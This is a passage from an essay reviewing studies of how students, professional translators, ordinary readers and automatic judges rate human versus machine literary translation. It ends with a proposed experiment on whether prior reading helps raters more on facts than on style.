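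The benefit of seeing the whole document is also unmeasured here, because all the groups saw it. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) treats the choice of raters, the context they see and the reference translations as separate factors. Even an expert translator who sees sentences in isolation can't notice, for example, that a character's name changes between them.

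### Students and professionals judging literary translation

A translation of fiction can be accurate and still lose the author's style. Zhang, Zhao and Eger (2024), in *How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?*, compared published translations of literary paragraphs with machine translations. The raters were professional translators and students of linguistics or translation, and all of them could see the original. The researchers assumed that the published translation was better and counted how often raters preferred it to translations from the strongest systems.

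When students and professionals scored translations on the same 0 to 6 scale, students preferred the published translation in 42.5% of cases and professionals in 94.4%. Part of this gap arises because no professional covered German to Chinese, where the students did especially badly. In the three language pairs that both groups covered, the students' average was 48%, which still leaves a gap of 46 percentage points.

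Changing the procedure made almost as much difference. When the same students picked the best and worst of four or five translations, they preferred the published one in 82% of cases. Some of that improvement may reflect how the study counted ties. A student who scored the published translation and GPT-4o's equally counted as failing to recognise the better one, but choosing the best didn't allow ties. The rate rose only from 60% to 67% for German to English, but from 25% to 95% for German to Chinese.

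The study had only one student rater for each language pair and four professional raters in total. As in the fifty-author study, the professionals' near-perfect score may also partly reflect shared taste, since they were judging other translators' work.

Marking errors worked badly in this study. Students who marked errors favoured the published translation in 42.7% of cases. Professionals seem to have favoured it in about 63% of cases when they marked errors, according to a chart in the version that Zhang, Zhao and Eger published in 2025, far below the 94% they reached with simple scores. A list of errors probably misses much of what makes a literary translation good. About 17% of GPT-4o's translations contained no marked errors but still fell short of the human ones in wording or style. The professionals also objected that translators sometimes omit or alter something on purpose. In news,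 by contrast, most of the serious errors were mistranslations, which raters can mark.

For *Large language models effectively leverage document-level context for literary translation*, Karpinska and Iyyer (2023) had translators fluent in both the source and target languages mark errors and say which translation they preferred.

### English readers who never see the original

Most people who buy a translated novel can't read the original, so in *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026) asked 15 avid readers to judge English translations of French, Polish and Japanese novels without seeing the originals. Each read the opening of two novels, about 8,000 words, in both a published translation and one by recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They said which version they would rather continue reading, then compared the two again in short passages.

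Readers preferred the human translation in 19 of 30 comparisons of whole openings (63%) and in 522 of 772 comparisons of short passages (68%). Only the second result was statistically significant, but the percentages are close, so the difference in significance may come mostly from the number of judgements. The two readers of each novel preferred the same version of the whole opening for only 6 of the 15 novels.

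The raters could not reliably tell which translation was the machine's, and were right in 17 of 30 comparisons. In 28 of the 30, they thought the version they preferred was the human one, much as readers of ChatGPT's poems had done. They can therefore prefer human translation without being able to recognise it reliably.

Without the original, these readers could judge how well a phrase worked but not whether it was accurate. One preferred "violin" to "fiddle" because it made more sense in context, and another liked "bento containers" better than "plastic containers". Someone who could read the Polish or Japanese might say that the less appealing word was the accurate one, or that both were acceptable. The readers' preferences also varied greatly by book. For one novel, they chose the machine's version in 88% of the passages, which is a reason to doubt Zhang and colleagues' assumption that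 a published translation is always better.

Automatic judges have access to the original, but in this study they all rated the machine translation higher. One was a measure from *LiTransProQA*, which Zhang, Zhao and colleagues designed because existing measures overrated machine translation. The translation program had used a modified version of that measure to review its own drafts, so the measure may have been especially likely to rate the final translation highly.

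*Better Literary Translation* (2026) relies on automatic judges because bilingual raters with literary expertise are scarce and expensive. Its four models agreed on 89% of comparisons between translation systems, but a shared bias could explain that agreement.

### Checking a fact and recognising a style

Access to the source almost certainly helps raters judge facts more than style, because a rater who can't consult the book has little basis for checking a summary's claim that two characters married. But raters can gain access by reading the book or searching it, and none of these studies compares raters who already knew the book with raters who had just read it. Prior knowledge may save time without improving accuracy, or it may help mainly with noticing omissions and checking claims that depend on the whole plot.

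In tests of style, experts on Dennett did little better than blog readers, and friends picked out the real person only modestly more often than chance. These tests and *FABLES* are too different to show whether knowing the source matters more for judging facts than for judging style. The style tests had a known answer and often a convincing imitation. In *FABLES*, the readers' own judgments served as the correct answers, so an error they all missed would go undetected.

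The two tasks are also hard to separate. The writers in *Reading Subtext* objected to as many interpretations as plain errors, and literary translators may change a detail to preserve an effect. A judge who knows the source well could recognise that a sentence changes a detail but keeps the spirit of the original, whereas a simple check would mark the sentence as wrong.

A direct test of whether prior reading improves accuracy more on facts than on style would use the same novels for two tasks. Some raters would have read the novels before the study, some would read them for it, and some would only be able to search the text. In the first task, they would judge factual claims, half of which the researchers had deliberately made false. In the second, they would choose between a genuine passage and an imitation from which the researchers had removed any factual clues. Guessing would be right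 half the time on both tasks.

Suppose prior reading raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on facts and 5 on style, with scores averaging around 70%. Comparing two of the groups would then take about 290 independent judgements per group on each task for an 80% chance of detecting that the gain was larger on facts. Every rater should also check a summary of a short story that none of them had read. If the raters who already knew the novels did better on that too, part of their advantage would come from being more careful.
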